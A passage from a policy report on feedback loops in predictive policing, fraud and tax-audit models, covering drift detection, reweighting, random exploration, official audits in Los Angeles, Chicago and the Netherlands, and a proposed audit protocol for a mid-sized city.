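Companies and agencies that run such models often use drift detectors, programs that raise an alarm when incoming data change or a model's errors increase. Gower-Winter and colleagues tested two common detectors on simulated data with performative drift, in which each prediction made similar cases more frequent. DDM, which monitors errors, missed the drift in every scenario because the feedback did not make the predictions less accurate and sometimes made them more so. ADWIN, which monitored the data in their tests, detected all but the weakest drift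 when the model in use was causing it, but it would raise the same alarm for a change the model had not caused.

An alarm triggered by forecast errors could mislead police in two ways. In a detection loop, officers find crime where the forecast sent them, so the forecast looks accurate and the alarm doesn't go off. If patrols instead prevent the predicted crimes, the forecast looks inaccurate and the alarm goes off. Police who respond by retraining the model may then withdraw the patrols that were working.

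Alarms based on the data miss a feedback loop that has settled, because they respond to change and a settled loop no longer produces any. Gower-Winter and colleagues found that performative drift had to be detected before the model reached its stable state. A city that has sent nearly all its patrols to one area for years could therefore have steady data that triggers no alarm.

Their own test, CheckerBoard, temporarily replaces the model's predictions with a fixed pattern, like the squares of a chessboard, and swaps the pattern after a set number of cases. If cases of a certain kind repeatedly become more common wherever they receive a certain prediction, the predictions are probably the cause, since outside events would rarely follow the same pattern. False alarm rates ranged from 0 to 20%. The test can still fail when outside changes happen to coincide with the swaps. It also requires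 deliberately wrong predictions, which in policing could mean leaving a dangerous street without a patrol.

Some changes also don't matter for the decision. Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu (2026), in *Deciding When to Decide*, give the example of two police districts with a boundary that balances the demand for officers between them. If demand grows equally everywhere, a drift detector may raise an alarm even though the boundary is still in the best place. If the same amount of demand moves from one district to the other, the boundary should change. Their method estimates how much worse the current decision is than the best available one, and raises an alarm only when the gap exceeds a chosen limit. However, the method takes the new data as given. If extra patrols had produced the apparent demand on one side, it could recommend moving the boundary unnecessarily.

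### Fraud alerts

Fraud detection has the same problem. A bank's model scores payments, and investigators check mainly those that trigger an alert. Their findings become the labels for the next round of training. Other payments usually count as legitimate unless a customer complains, so the labels are selective.

Suppose criminals use two methods, large purchases abroad and many small purchases at home, and the model raises alerts only for the large purchases abroad. Investigators catch 80% of the frauds abroad, and customers report a quarter of the frauds that investigators miss. The criminals then learn which payments the bank checks and switch to small purchases at home.

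| | Actual frauds before | Recorded before | Actual frauds after | Recorded after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large purchases abroad | 100 | 85 | 40 | 34 |
| Small purchases at home | 20 | 5 | 80 | 20 |
| Total | 120 | 90 | 120 | 54 |

In this example, recorded fraud falls by 40% because fraudsters have switched to another method, although the actual amount of fraud has not changed. The bank could instead attribute the fall to deterrence, to an outside event such as the arrest of a gang, or to less thorough investigations.

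Retraining would only partly correct the mistake. Small purchases now account for twice as many frauds as large ones, but still for fewer of the recorded frauds. The 60 small-purchase frauds that were missed enter the training data as legitimate payments, so the model underestimates the risk of such purchases. If investigators keep checking mainly purchases abroad, the labels will remain skewed towards alerts of that kind.

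Lending has a stricter version of the same gap. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes training data that include only approved loans. A bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. It also may never learn whether a payment it blocked was legitimate, though a fraud it missed can come to light through a complaint.

Gower-Winter and colleagues also tried CheckerBoard on credit card payments, adding artificial feedback because no real data with known performative drift existed. CheckerBoard failed at every strength of feedback tested. Only 0.172% of the payments were fraudulent, so the 1,000 payments between swaps would have included fewer than two frauds on average (calculated here). A bank could run the test for longer, but during the test it would have to treat some suspicious payments as safe and some ordinary ones as suspicious.

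## Random checks, reweighting and outside data as corrections

An agency that knows how often its officers visited each area can correct its records without running an experiment like CheckerBoard. But it needs new checks or outside data for areas its officers never visit.

### Weighting records by the chance of a patrol

Suppose police make 90 visits to area A and 10 to area B over 100 days, and find a crime on half the visits to each. They log 45 crimes in A and 5 in B. Dividing each count by the share of days with a visit gives 50 for both areas (45/0.9 and 5/0.1). Survey researchers have weighted their data this way since Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson described the method in 1952.

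Ensign and colleagues get the same result by discarding records. If an area receives 90% of patrols, the database drops 90% of the crimes that officers discover there. If it receives 10%, the database drops 10%. In the example, about 4.5 records remain for each area. In the urn model, the rule is to draw a second ball after each find and add the new ball only if the second one has the other colour. With a share x of red balls, and crime rates a and b, new red and black balls then arrive at rates of

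x × a × (1 − x) and (1 − x) × b × x

The factor x(1 − x) appears in both rates, so new balls arrive in the ratio of a to b regardless of the urn's contents, and patrols end up distributed in proportion to crime.

Discarding wastes data (41 of the 50 records here), while weighting keeps all of it. But police can discard records before entering the rest into a commercial program they cannot alter. Ensign and colleagues tested this kind of filter on PredPol's formula with Oakland data, running a simulated year 300 times with the filter and 300 times without. Without it, the split of patrols varied widely between runs and did not settle at the correct value. With it, the split was still noisy but varied around the correct value.

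Reported crimes do not need this correction, so police must label each record as coming from an officer or the public. When the data contain both, Ensign and colleagues also give full weight to reports from the area the officer did not visit. That step seems unnecessary because filtering only the discovered crimes already produces the ratio of a to b. With the extra step, Oakland's Top1 would settle at 55.2% of patrols instead of the correct 56.7% (calculated here for equal weights).

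The correction becomes unstable when officers rarely visit an area. The table continues the example, in which there is crime to find on 50 of the 100 days. The margins, calculated for this report, are one standard deviation.

| Visits in 100 days | Expected records | Weight of each record | Estimated days with crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 45 | 1.1 | 50, give or take 5 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 50, give or take 16 |
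| 1 | 0 or 1 | 100 | Either 0 or 100 |
| 0 | 0 | Undefined | No estimate |

If police visit an area only once and find crime, the area looks as bad as any place could. An agency can cap the weights to prevent this, but then it underestimates crime in the areas it visits least.

The last row describes most of the map when police patrol only the top-ranked boxes. Each box is then either certain to be patrolled or certain not to be. Every record from a patrolled box gets a weight of 1, so the correction changes nothing, and the discarding version would discard every discovered crime. Reweighting therefore works only if chance plays some part in where patrols go. It also requires knowing the true probability of a visit, which can differ greatly from the software's recommendation, as it did in Plainfield.

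Even with perfect patrol logs, the method assumes that officers notice the same share of crime everywhere. If they overlook half of it in B, the corrected figure for B will be half what it should be. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail when recorded crime does not follow true crime. Weighting also cannot recover crimes that happen only when the patrol car has left.

### Patrols sent in order to learn

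Exploration means sending some patrols or checks where the model does not recommend them, in order to learn. It usually reduces the number of catches. Suppose officers find crime on 50% of visits to area A and 10% of visits to area B. If all 100 visits go to A, the expected total is 50 crimes. If a coin toss decides the area for 10 of the visits, about five go to B and the expected total falls to 48.

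Now suppose crime in B rises until officers would find some on 70% of visits. Police who never go there would keep finding 50 crimes per 100 visits in A when they could find 70 in B. With five visits to B, they would expect 3.5 finds instead of 0.5. Three or more finds would happen less than 1% of the time at the old rate, so they would probably notice the change within 100 visits.

This is much slower on a real map. If a city with 1,000 squares sends two of its 20 patrols to random squares each shift, each square gets a random visit about once in 500 shifts. At three shifts a day, five visits to every square would take more than two years. Police would have to group similar squares and estimate one rate for each group, which could hide a change on a single street.

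Exploration alone also does not correct the records. Suppose Oakland sent a fifth of its patrols to Top1 or Top2 by coin toss, let the records decide the rest, and counted only discovered crime. Top1 would settle at 71% of patrols (calculated here). That is better than 100%, but well above its proportional share of 56.7%, because officers would still log more crime where they went more often. If the city also weighted the records, Top1's share of the weighted records would settle at the correct 56.7%.

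Elzayn and colleagues studied how much exploration police would need to be certain of a fair result, meaning that offenders in every district face nearly the same risk of arrest. In their main model, each officer catches one offender as long as any remain. If a district has seven offenders, sending ten officers reveals the exact number, but sending five reveals only that there are at least five.

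One proof shows that an algorithm can guarantee fairness for every possible pattern of crime only if it repeatedly sends each district at least half as many officers as the district has residents. Two patterns could be identical on ordinary days and differ only on rare days, when one has about twice as much crime as the other. Only an enormous deployment on such a day would reveal the difference. No police force is that large, so no algorithm could offer this guarantee in a real city.

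But the proof depends on implausible days, such as one with 10,000 crimes in a district of 10,000 people. If daily crime follows a Poisson distribution, the standard pattern for independent events, the algorithm can learn enough about rare days from ordinary ones. Police can then follow their best current estimates, as long as the algorithm repeats the previous day's plan whenever the new one would leave a district with no officers. Otherwise, a mistaken estimate for that district might never change.

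Elzayn and colleagues tested this version on reported crime in Philadelphia's 21 districts, with 500 officers and an average of 564 crimes a day. It came close to the best fair allocation well before the end of 2,000 simulated days. It underestimated crime in every district, but by a similar proportion, so the split of officers was still about right. With 400 officers, the fairness limit did not reduce arrests as long as it allowed the risk of arrest to differ by up to four percentage points between districts. The simulation treats reported crimes as all crimes and assumes that patrols deter none of them, so it probably makes learning look easier than it would be in practice.

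### Random tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits about 15,000 tax returns a year that it selects at random within groups based on income and tax credits, according to *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022). Examiners check each return almost line by line. These random audits made up about 2% of audited returns for the 2014 tax year, according to *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024).

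The IRS trains one of its main risk models only on its random audits. When an ordinary audit finds unpaid tax, the result does not enter that model's training data, so it cannot raise the scores of similar returns in later years. This prevents the detection loop, and police could do the same by training a forecast only on data from random patrols.

Henderson and colleagues worked with the IRS to measure what random checks cost. They treated the random audits from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population, so they knew what any audit would find. Each year, an algorithm chose 600 returns from more than 10,000. The table shows the tax recovered over the whole period, the share of audits that found less than $200, and two measures of how well each method estimated average underpayment among all taxpayers.

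| How the algorithm chose returns | Tax recovered | Found under $200 | Average error of the estimate | Random variation of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at random | $12.7 million | 53% | 1.5% | 14.7% |
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 37% | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| Highest predictions, with 10% at random | $41.3 million | 38% | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| At random, with higher chances for riskier returns | $41.5 million | 38% | 0.4% | 31.0% |

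Choosing entirely at random recovered less than a third as much tax as following the predictions. But making a small share of the choices at random reduced the tax recovered by only about 5%, a difference within the margin of error, and cut the average error from 16.4% to 6.1%.

The last method combines exploration with reweighting. It sorts returns into groups by predicted underpayment, draws more often from the riskier groups and weights each result by the inverse of its chance of selection. The average error almost disappears, but the estimate varies about twice as much as one from a fully random sample, because a few results have very large weights.

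Choosing audits by the predictions alone worked well partly because the predictions were often wrong, which led the algorithm to audit many returns that a random draw might have picked. Henderson and colleagues warn that this accidental exploration may not be enough in a larger population. Police have even less reason to rely on it, since PredPol's boxes in Los Angeles hardly moved from one day to the next.

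Elzayn, Smith and colleagues estimated that the IRS audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others, although it does not record race. Much of the gap arises among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. The researchers used nearly 72,000 random audits to calculate what other selection rules would have found, which ordinary audits could not have shown. If the IRS had selected claimants by total unpaid tax, it would have audited Black claimants less often than others. The gap came largely from a policy of looking for overclaimed credits rather than all unpaid tax, which includes tax on hidden business income. Retraining the model on better data would not have changed that policy.

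Random selection does not help with violations that examiners fail to notice. *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, shows how large this problem can be. Random IRS audits pointed to $145 billion a year in unreported tax from individuals for 2014 to 2016. The IRS raised this to $278 billion to allow for what examiners had missed, so nearly half of the final figure is a statistical adjustment. GAO criticised the IRS for not investigating why examiners miss so much. The estimate also came out six years after the last tax year it covers, which is far too late for a system that redirects patrols every day.

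The programme takes a lot of staff time, and the yearly sample has been shrinking. GAO has since reported that the IRS was short of enforcement staff even before the 2025 job cuts. The IRS is testing AI models that choose the research sample more efficiently, but GAO found that it had not finished documenting them. Incomplete records could make the results hard to use, because weighting requires knowing each return's exact chance of selection.

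Insurers face the same choice between catching fraud and learning to detect it better. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) proposes investigating the most suspicious claims most often, but not always, and giving even the least suspicious ones a small chance of being checked. A customs office could select containers for inspection in the same way, though this would delay some harmless cargo.

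Where violations are very rare, a small random sample contains almost none. In the card data that Gower-Winter and colleagues used, 0.172% of payments were fraudulent, so investigators would have to check about 58,000 random payments to find 100 frauds. Checking the cases where the model's prediction is least certain takes less work. But *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) cites research showing that such checks mainly help with changes in cases similar to those an agency already examines. Random checks are better at detecting changes elsewhere, such as a new kind of fraud among payments that all look safe.

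### Reports, surveys and areas without the system

Police could instead train the model only on reported crime, which breaks the detection loop without reassigning patrols. But they would then have no usable data on drug dealing and other offences that nobody reports, and differences in reporting would remain. In FRA's simulations, when two districts had nearly equal true crime but residents of one reported more than twice as large a share of it, the district with less crime could end up with the most patrols.

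FRA recommends encouraging more people to report crimes. In its survey, 25% said one reason they didn't report a burglary was that they expected the police to do nothing, and 7% cited a general lack of trust. But a campaign that reached only people who already trusted the police could backfire by widening the gap in reporting between districts.

Victimisation surveys offer a way to correct for unreported crime. If a district has 100 reported burglaries and 20% of the victims surveyed there say they went to the police, the estimated total is 100/0.2 = 500. But few people in any survey are recent victims. A survey of 10,000 people, of whom 10% were victims, would include about 50 victims in each of 20 districts. If 10 of the 50 had reported the crime, the 95% range for the reporting rate would run from about 9% to 31%, and the estimated number of burglaries from about 320 to 1,120 (calculated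 here).

National surveys are larger but provide little information about differences within a city. For their Baltimore simulation, Semsar and colleagues averaged national reporting rates for each type of crime, weighted by Baltimore's mix of offences, and got 40%. Dividing every neighbourhood's reports by 40% would not change how the neighbourhoods rank. Using separate rates for burglary and assault would correct the balance between offences, but not between neighbourhoods that trust the police to different degrees.

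Even exact district rates would not show which streets within a district have the most crime, a limit that Akpinar and colleagues encountered in Bogotá. Victim surveys also miss drug sales, which have no victim to report them.

FRA also stresses the need for a "clean" source of fresh data that the model's predictions have not influenced. Police could create one by choosing some areas at random and never using the forecast there. Officers in those areas would need a fixed patrol schedule, since ordinary hot spots policing produces the same loop. Police would also have to keep the areas' records separate, unlike in the Los Angeles trial, where both maps drew on the same data. They could then train the model on those records or compare its forecasts with them, and auditors could use them too.

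Residents of the comparison areas would lose some protection if the system worked. Crime that moved into those areas from patrolled ones would also distort the comparison, so comparison areas should not border patrolled ones. A small city might need years to collect enough data, since even the Philadelphia trial recorded too few crimes in three months for precise results.

### Limits on forecasts and fairness penalties

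Some remedies change the model instead of the data. FRA tested regularisation, a mathematical restriction that keeps forecasts or patrol shares from becoming extreme. The loop continues if the restriction is too weak, but an overly strong one makes the system useless by giving every area nearly the same forecast. FRA reports "some success" with such methods, but found that correcting only the historical data did little. That fits its simulation of Berlin, where a loop formed even from accurate records. FRA recommends combining several remedies, including the discarding rule of Ensign and colleagues.

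A fairness penalty restricts the differences between groups of residents. Mohler and colleagues (2018) added one to PredPol's formula, according to Semsar and colleagues. In outline, such a method chooses the parameters that maximise

fit to the crime records − k × difference in patrols between groups

where k sets how much accuracy the agency is willing to give up. With k = 0 the model is the ordinary one, and a very large k forces nearly equal patrols for each group. Mohler and colleagues found that fairness in this sense came at some cost in accuracy.

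Splitting patrols equally between groups can be unfair to victims. If one group suffers twice as many robberies, its members get less protection for each robbery. The penalty also leaves the detection loop in place within each group. Suppose a city has two Black and two white neighbourhoods, all with equal crime. The penalty could keep patrol totals for Black and white residents equal while the loop sent all of each group's patrols to one of its two neighbourhoods.

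In a master's thesis, *Feedback loops and bias in machine learning algorithms for predictive policing*, Vedege (2025) combined a fairness penalty with discarding in a copy of PredPol. This reduced the feedback loop and spread police attention more evenly between demographic groups, but lowered the forecasts' accuracy score. In a real city, such a drop would be hard to interpret. If police have recorded too much crime in one area, a model that corrects for this will match the records less well, even if it is closer to the truth.

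### Random stops and uncovered hot spots

Exploration is harder to justify when it means stopping people. A patrol on a randomly chosen street inconveniences few residents, but a random stop detains someone nobody suspects, mainly to improve a database. American law reflects this concern. In *Delaware v. Prouse* (1979), the Supreme Court barred police from stopping individual cars at random to check licences. It allowed checkpoints for drunk drivers in 1990, but in 2000 rejected checkpoints whose main purpose was to find drugs.

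Defenders of random checks can reply that targeted checks also fall on innocent people, and fall on some groups far more than others. In the tax simulation, 37% of audits based on the highest predictions found almost nothing. A random check also carries no accusation if the agency explains how it chose the person. This argument is stronger for tax returns than for street stops, but even an audit can do harm. Henderson and colleagues note that people may see an audit that finds nothing as unfair, and may comply less afterwards. An equal chance of an audit also doesn't mean an equal burden, since the IRS usually freezes the refunds of the poorest taxpayers while it audits them.

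Random patrols have these problems too, because officers on patrol stop people. Semsar and colleagues cite the legal scholar Michelle Alexander's argument that a police presence often reassures white neighbourhoods but causes fear in Black ones. An agency can avoid some of this by separating measurement from enforcement, for example by using trained observers like those in Jersey City. To check a list of people at risk of being shot, an agency could use hospital records of gunshot wounds instead of watching randomly chosen residents.

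Police commanders are more likely to object that exploration takes officers away from places they know to be dangerous. If an hour of patrol prevents 0.2 crimes in a known hot spot and 0.05 on a random street, moving 10 of 100 hours from hot spots to random streets would reduce the number of crimes prevented from 20 to 18.5. If one of the additional crimes were a shooting, few commanders would want to tell the victim's family that officers had been sent elsewhere to collect data.

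The loss could be smaller in practice. The last hours of patrol in a hot spot probably prevent less crime than the first, so police could use those last hours for exploratory patrols. Crews may also have time to spare, as many in the Philadelphia trial seemed to. Random visits can also deter offenders who would otherwise learn the pattern of patrols.

The case for exploration also depends on the offence. Police learn of nearly all murders whether or not a patrol is nearby, so they would gain little information by moving patrols away from a street with many shootings. Data on drug dealing, however, come almost entirely from police enforcement. Moving a few drug patrols to random streets would therefore teach police much more, and would probably put fewer lives at risk.

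## What audits have found and what a useful audit must measure

A police force that adopts these corrections also needs to check that they work. Official auditors in Los Angeles, Chicago and the Netherlands have examined predictive systems, and they had access to data that outside researchers rarely get. None of them tested for a detection loop, although the auditors in the two American cities came close to having the data for such a test.

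### Maps in Los Angeles and the Netherlands

In May 2018, the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a campaign group, asked the inspector general to review predictive policing, according to MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can't measure PredPol's effect on crime*. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General published the review in 2019 as *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies*. The review covers PredPol and Operation LASER, a programme against gun violence that combined a list of people with a map of "LASER Zones".

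The auditors tried to compare the time officers spent in PredPol's boxes with changes in vehicle crime, but the police had two conflicting logs of that time. One relied on officers to enter a code when they arrived and when they left, and the other used GPS in the patrol cars. For the Devonshire division in 2018, the first log showed 3,877 hours and the second 901. For Harbor, the figures were 9 and 373. The auditors therefore did not analyse the effect by division or by quarter. *Illusion of AI neutrality* (Butt, 2026) cites their finding that vehicle crime fell by only 3% although officers spent 41% more time in the boxes. The 41% comes from the hand-entered log, so it is weak evidence of what patrols achieved.

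The GPS log for January 2019 shows 24,247 visits to 1,359 boxes. The most visited box, with 458 visits, contained a police building. The auditors counted only boxes that officers had visited. If they had also counted the boxes that the software chose but nobody visited, they could have compared the crime records from both groups and roughly estimated how patrols change the records.

Analysts drew the LASER Zones around clusters of gun crime and kept them for nine to 12 months. Police might then replace a zone with a new one if its crime had dropped to a low level. This rule drives the deterrence loop, in which successful patrols lead to their own withdrawal. From 2017 to 2018, violent crime fell by 5% in the zones and by 4% outside them. The zones did better than their surroundings in seven divisions and the same or worse in six. Cars parked at police buildings inside three of the zones accounted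 for up to a third of the recorded patrol time. The auditors drew no conclusion about whether the programme reduced crime.

For *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit examined controls rather than results, using documents and interviews to judge how well each organisation managed a fixed list of risks. Three of the nine algorithms met all the basic requirements. CAS, the police forecasting system, did not meet several of them, and the police did not check it for bias.

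The full Dutch text of the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Algoritmes getoetst* warns that forecasts are likely to be skewed if police checked some neighbourhoods more intensively in the past. Under its audit questions about models and data, auditors had to establish whether the data contained bias and whether anyone monitored the output, but not whether patrols directed by a forecast produced the data for later forecasts.

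The police rejected some of the findings, and the Court called their reply worrying. That November, the justice minister told parliament in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het artikel 'Rekenkamer waarschuwt voor mogelijke vooringenomenheid bij politie-algoritmes'* (Yeşilgöz-Zegerius, 2022) that the auditors had applied the wrong privacy law. The same answers contain the clearest official account of a detection loop in any of these cases. Dutch police distinguish incidents that citizens report from incidents that officers find themselves. They had built CAS mainly on citizens' reports to avoid a feedback loop, and were still investigating how far the two kinds of incident had become mixed.

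The minister gave no figures for the mix, which probably differed by offence. At the time, 160 local teams used CAS for burglary, 71 used it for youth nuisance and no more than ten used it for drugs. Counting the officer-found incidents for each offence would have been an easy first test for a feedback loop.

The police had also decided that CAS needed no data protection assessment, partly because it was no longer a new technology after ten years of use. But a feedback loop needs years of retraining to build up, so a system's age is a poor reason to scrutinize it less. According to the Algorithm Register, the police later carried out a human rights assessment and reviewed the system's risks every year.

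### Lists of people in Los Angeles and Chicago

The person-based part of Operation LASER had a feedback loop in its written rules. Each police division kept a list of at least 12 "Chronic Offenders", ranked by points. These included five points for gang membership and one for each "quality police contact" in the past two years. Officers received the list so they could seek these people out. A contact could then add a point and help keep the person on the list. Police staff told the auditors that only contacts connected with a gun incident counted, but no document defined the term.

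The auditors could not find out how often this happened. The database listed 637 people but did not record when police had added or removed them, so nobody could compare a person's points before and after selection. For about half the actions in the database, the auditors could not tell whether the programme had prompted them. Among people with detailed scores, 44% had at most one recorded arrest for a violent crime.

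Requiring at least 12 names causes the same problem as a fixed number of patrol slots, because someone must fill the list even when few people are dangerous. The auditors recommended dropping the minimum, recording dates and reasons, and letting people appeal. The police proposed to stop counting contacts and gang membership. In April 2019, the police chief planned to scrap the programme, according to Police Magazine (2019).

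The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) covers the last two of the six versions of Chicago's heat list. Both gave a score to everyone police had arrested in the previous four years, almost 400,000 people in 2018. A gunshot victim with no arrest received no score, because the police had identity numbers only for people they had arrested. Arrests raised scores whether or not they led to a conviction. From 2015 officers quoted the scores in arrest reports, and people police had warned because of a score could face harsher charges at their next arrest. These practices fit the feedback loop that RAND's study of the pilot had hinted at.

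The police did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019. The auditors rightly called the scores unreliable, but the delay also created a natural experiment. People first arrested shortly before the 2016 update received a score, while those first arrested shortly after it had none for more than two years. The advisory does not compare later arrests in the two groups among people whose histories would have produced a high score. With that comparison, the auditors could have estimated whether the score itself led to arrests. They could then have checked whether those arrests raised people's risk ratings in the 2019 version.

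Earlier evaluations had not kept up with the software either. When RAND's evaluation of the first version came out, the police announced that they were already using the fifth, and nobody evaluated versions two to five. In August 2019 the department still had not received the algorithm from the university team that built it. The department ended the programme that November, and the auditors told it to remove the scores from its databases. Deleting the scores would protect the people on the list, but unless a copy was archived, it would also destroy the evidence of what the scores had done.

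### What happened afterwards

Police have tended to respond to criticism by closing a system rather than measuring its effects. The Dutch police were due to re-evaluate their tool for predicting violence in 2023, but withdrew it because they doubted its usefulness (NL Times, *Police no longer use algorithm that predicts who will become violent*, 2023). Closures are common across government, and Carnegie UK's *Automating Public Services* (2024) identifies 61 cancelled decision systems in several countries. Each closure may have been justified, but the next police force to buy such a system learns little from it.

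Later official audits show that much basic information is still missing. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) counted 433 AI systems in 70 organisations, and only 5% of the systems were in the public register. The police had the most, with 23. In the court's *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024), vice-president Ewout Irrgang pointed out that organisations assess their own risks and gain from rating them as minimal, because they then face fewer requirements.

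In February 2026, Dutch inspectors reported that the probation service's system for predicting reoffending was wrong in 20% of cases (DutchNews, 2026). The service uses the system about 44,000 times a year. Auditors can use an error rate to identify a bad model, but they cannot tell from it whether closer supervision of people with high scores produced some of the recorded reoffending.

The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Little insight into effectiveness of over euro 3 billion of police spending* (2026) concerns criminal investigations rather than forecasts, but one finding matters for both. The police do not record detailed outcomes for investigations they start themselves. They also failed to act on about a quarter of serious crime reports in 2024, according to DutchNews' *Police shelved 10,000 serious crime reports, auditor finds*. A forecast that uses known suspects, as CAS did, would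 therefore depend partly on which reports detectives had time to pursue.

In Britain, campaigners and police still disagree about what these systems do. Amnesty International UK argued in its 2025 report that forecasts based on stop and search and similar records send officers back to neighbourhoods they already over-police. The National Police Chiefs' Council replied that the public would expect officers to concentrate where most crime is reported, and that visible patrols there deter it. Both could be right about different systems, so each force could help settle the dispute by publishing, for every tool, the share of input records that came from the public and the share that came from officers.

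### Why one inspection can miss a loop

Suppose two areas have equal crime, but crimes are recorded only when patrols discover them, so each area's count is proportional to its patrols. Every year the software is retrained on the previous year's records and gives each area patrols in proportion to the square of its count. If area A starts with 52% of the patrols, its share rises to 54%, 58%, 65%, 78% and 93% over the next five years.

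An auditor who examined only one of these years would find that A's share of patrols exactly matched its share of recorded crime. To detect the feedback loop, the auditor would need data from all the years, or a measure of crime that did not depend on patrols.

The audits described above mostly checked management, data quality or differences between groups at one point in time. These checks are still worthwhile, because a police force can't test for a feedback loop if it doesn't know when it put someone on a list. The dates that the Los Angeles auditors asked for would have made such a test possible.

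### What researchers and campaigners propose

Semsar and colleagues recommend that a city work with residents to simulate a system on the city's own data before using it. Baltimore's police adopted such tools without this kind of test. An audit can later measure recording rates on real patrols, and the city can rerun the simulation with those rates in place of the assumed ones.

An audit that checks only the model's parameters can miss biased recording. Semsar and colleagues describe a study by Brantingham that removed or added a percentage of crimes to imitate this bias. Adding 10% changed the parameters noticeably, but officers would have to leave out a larger share of crimes to cause a noticeable change.

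Impact assessments take place before a system goes into use. Amnesty International's *Netherlands* (2020) called for mandatory human rights assessments of predictive policing and said that no system then in use by the Dutch police had undergone a comprehensive one. An assessment can require a police force to state where its data come from and what would count as failure, but it cannot measure a feedback loop that forms only after deployment.

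Careful preparation did not prevent bias in Smart Check, a model that Amsterdam's welfare office piloted to select benefit applications for investigation. The Pulitzer Center recounts that the city consulted experts, ran bias tests and asked the people affected for their views before the pilot. In live use, the model was biased against different groups than it had been in the earlier tests, and the city abandoned it.

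Testing for a feedback loop requires logs that connect each forecast with the patrols and records that followed. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *CPD's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) does part of this for gunshot-detecting microphones, linking 17 months of alerts to the street stops that resulted. An audit of forecasts would also need to link the records from such stops to the next forecast.

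### An audit for a mid-sized city

A city of 300,000 people that uses software to choose which map boxes to patrol each shift could begin its audit with a log that shows, for each box, the forecast, the model version, the GPS record of any visit, and what officers found, even if they found nothing. Each crime record would show whether it came from the public or an officer. The city would keep old versions of the model so that auditors could rerun them on new data.

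The software would then choose twice as many boxes as officers can cover, and a random draw would decide which half get patrols. Police would still answer emergency calls in the other half. Total patrol hours would stay the same, though some would go to boxes with slightly lower forecasts. A few whole districts would also serve as comparison areas for at least two years, with a fixed patrol schedule and separate records. These are needed because the random draw measures only what a patrol does within days or weeks, while a feedback loop can take years to develop.

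The table lists what auditors would compare for each effect. "Held-back" boxes are those the software chose but the draw left without a patrol.

| Effect | Data | Comparison | Result that should trigger a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Crime records by source; GPS logs, including visits that found nothing | Records and next forecasts in patrolled and held-back boxes | Officers' own finds raise a box's next forecast: reweight those records or remove them |
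| Deterrence | Reported crime; hospital records of assaults | Patrolled and held-back boxes, during patrols and after they end | Crime falls during patrols and returns afterwards: set a minimum level of patrols that a lower forecast cannot cancel |
| Displacement | Reported crime by place, hour, offence and method | Unpatrolled streets that the draw placed near many patrols or near few | The rise elsewhere cancels more than half of the fall: change the tactics or patrol a wider area |
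| Outside drift | Reported crime and forecast errors | Districts on the fixed schedule and the rest of the city | Errors grow in both: retrain. Errors grow only where police use the forecast: look for a loop or adapting offenders first |

The city should choose and publish the limit for displacement, here one half, before it sees any results. Burglars who move from patrolled boxes to held-back ones would also make deterrence look stronger than it is.

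Auditors looking for a slow feedback loop would train a second model each time the city retrains the live one, using reported crime and the crimes officers find, weighted by the chance of a patrol. They would not use this second model to direct patrols. If the live model gives a district five percentage points more of the patrols than the second model does, and the gap has grown at two retrainings in a row, the city should stop retraining on crimes officers find until it knows why.

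Both models would still be wrong if residents of some districts are less likely to report crime than residents of others. A victimisation survey can test this if it compares large groups of districts instead of single ones. Suppose the city surveys 10,000 people, half in the districts with the most patrols and half in the rest, and one in ten in each group has been a victim. If 40% of the 500 victims in each group reported the crime, the margin of error is about four percentage points for each group. That is precise enough to detect whether residents of heavily patrolled districts have stopped calling the police.

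An outside body should repeat the comparisons every year and after each major change to the model. The police should not choose which versions that body examines. Butt notes that no formal, transparent, government-led audits have yet assessed police prediction tools in Canada for bias.

### When crimes are rare

Even a well-designed audit can fail if there are too few crimes to count. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% fall in crime, auditors need about 640 crimes in the patrolled and held-back boxes together, assuming that crimes occur independently. The next table applies this requirement to the invented city. It assumes that 5% of each type of crime would occur in the chosen boxes, roughly the share that PredPol's boxes captured in one Los Angeles division.

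| Offence | Crimes per year in the city | Crimes per year in the chosen boxes without patrols | Years needed to detect a 20% fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary and vehicle crime | 3,000 | 150 | 5 |
| Robbery | 300 | 15 | 47 |
| Homicide | 12 | 0.6 | About 1,200 |

Crimes cluster in practice, which would make the waits longer. No city can evaluate its patrols by counting homicides, and a year without a clear fall in robbery is almost no evidence either way about whether the patrols worked.

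A strong detection effect is much easier to find. If patrols double the number of drug offences on record, about 75 records are enough. A city that would otherwise record 50 drug offences a year in the chosen boxes could find the effect in about a year. The audit therefore works best on drug offences and stops, which are the records most likely to drive a feedback loop. If patrols added only 20%, as Lum and Isaac assumed for Oakland, auditors would need about 950 records.

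Several cities could shorten the wait by following the same protocol and pooling their results. Ten cities of this size would need about five years to detect a 20% fall in robbery. Auditors could also count nonfatal shootings as well as fatal ones. They could use emergency calls too, as long as they check whether patrols change people's willingness to call.

With so few crimes, "no significant effect" should never count as a pass. The city could decide beforehand that patrols may raise the number of records fed to the model by at most 20%. If the whole 95% range for the ratio is below 1.2, the system passes for that offence. If the whole range is above 1, the city corrects the data. Otherwise, the test continues. The PredPol trial in Southwest Los Angeles would not have passed under this rule, because its range ran from about 0.5 to 1.3.

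### Secrecy and publication

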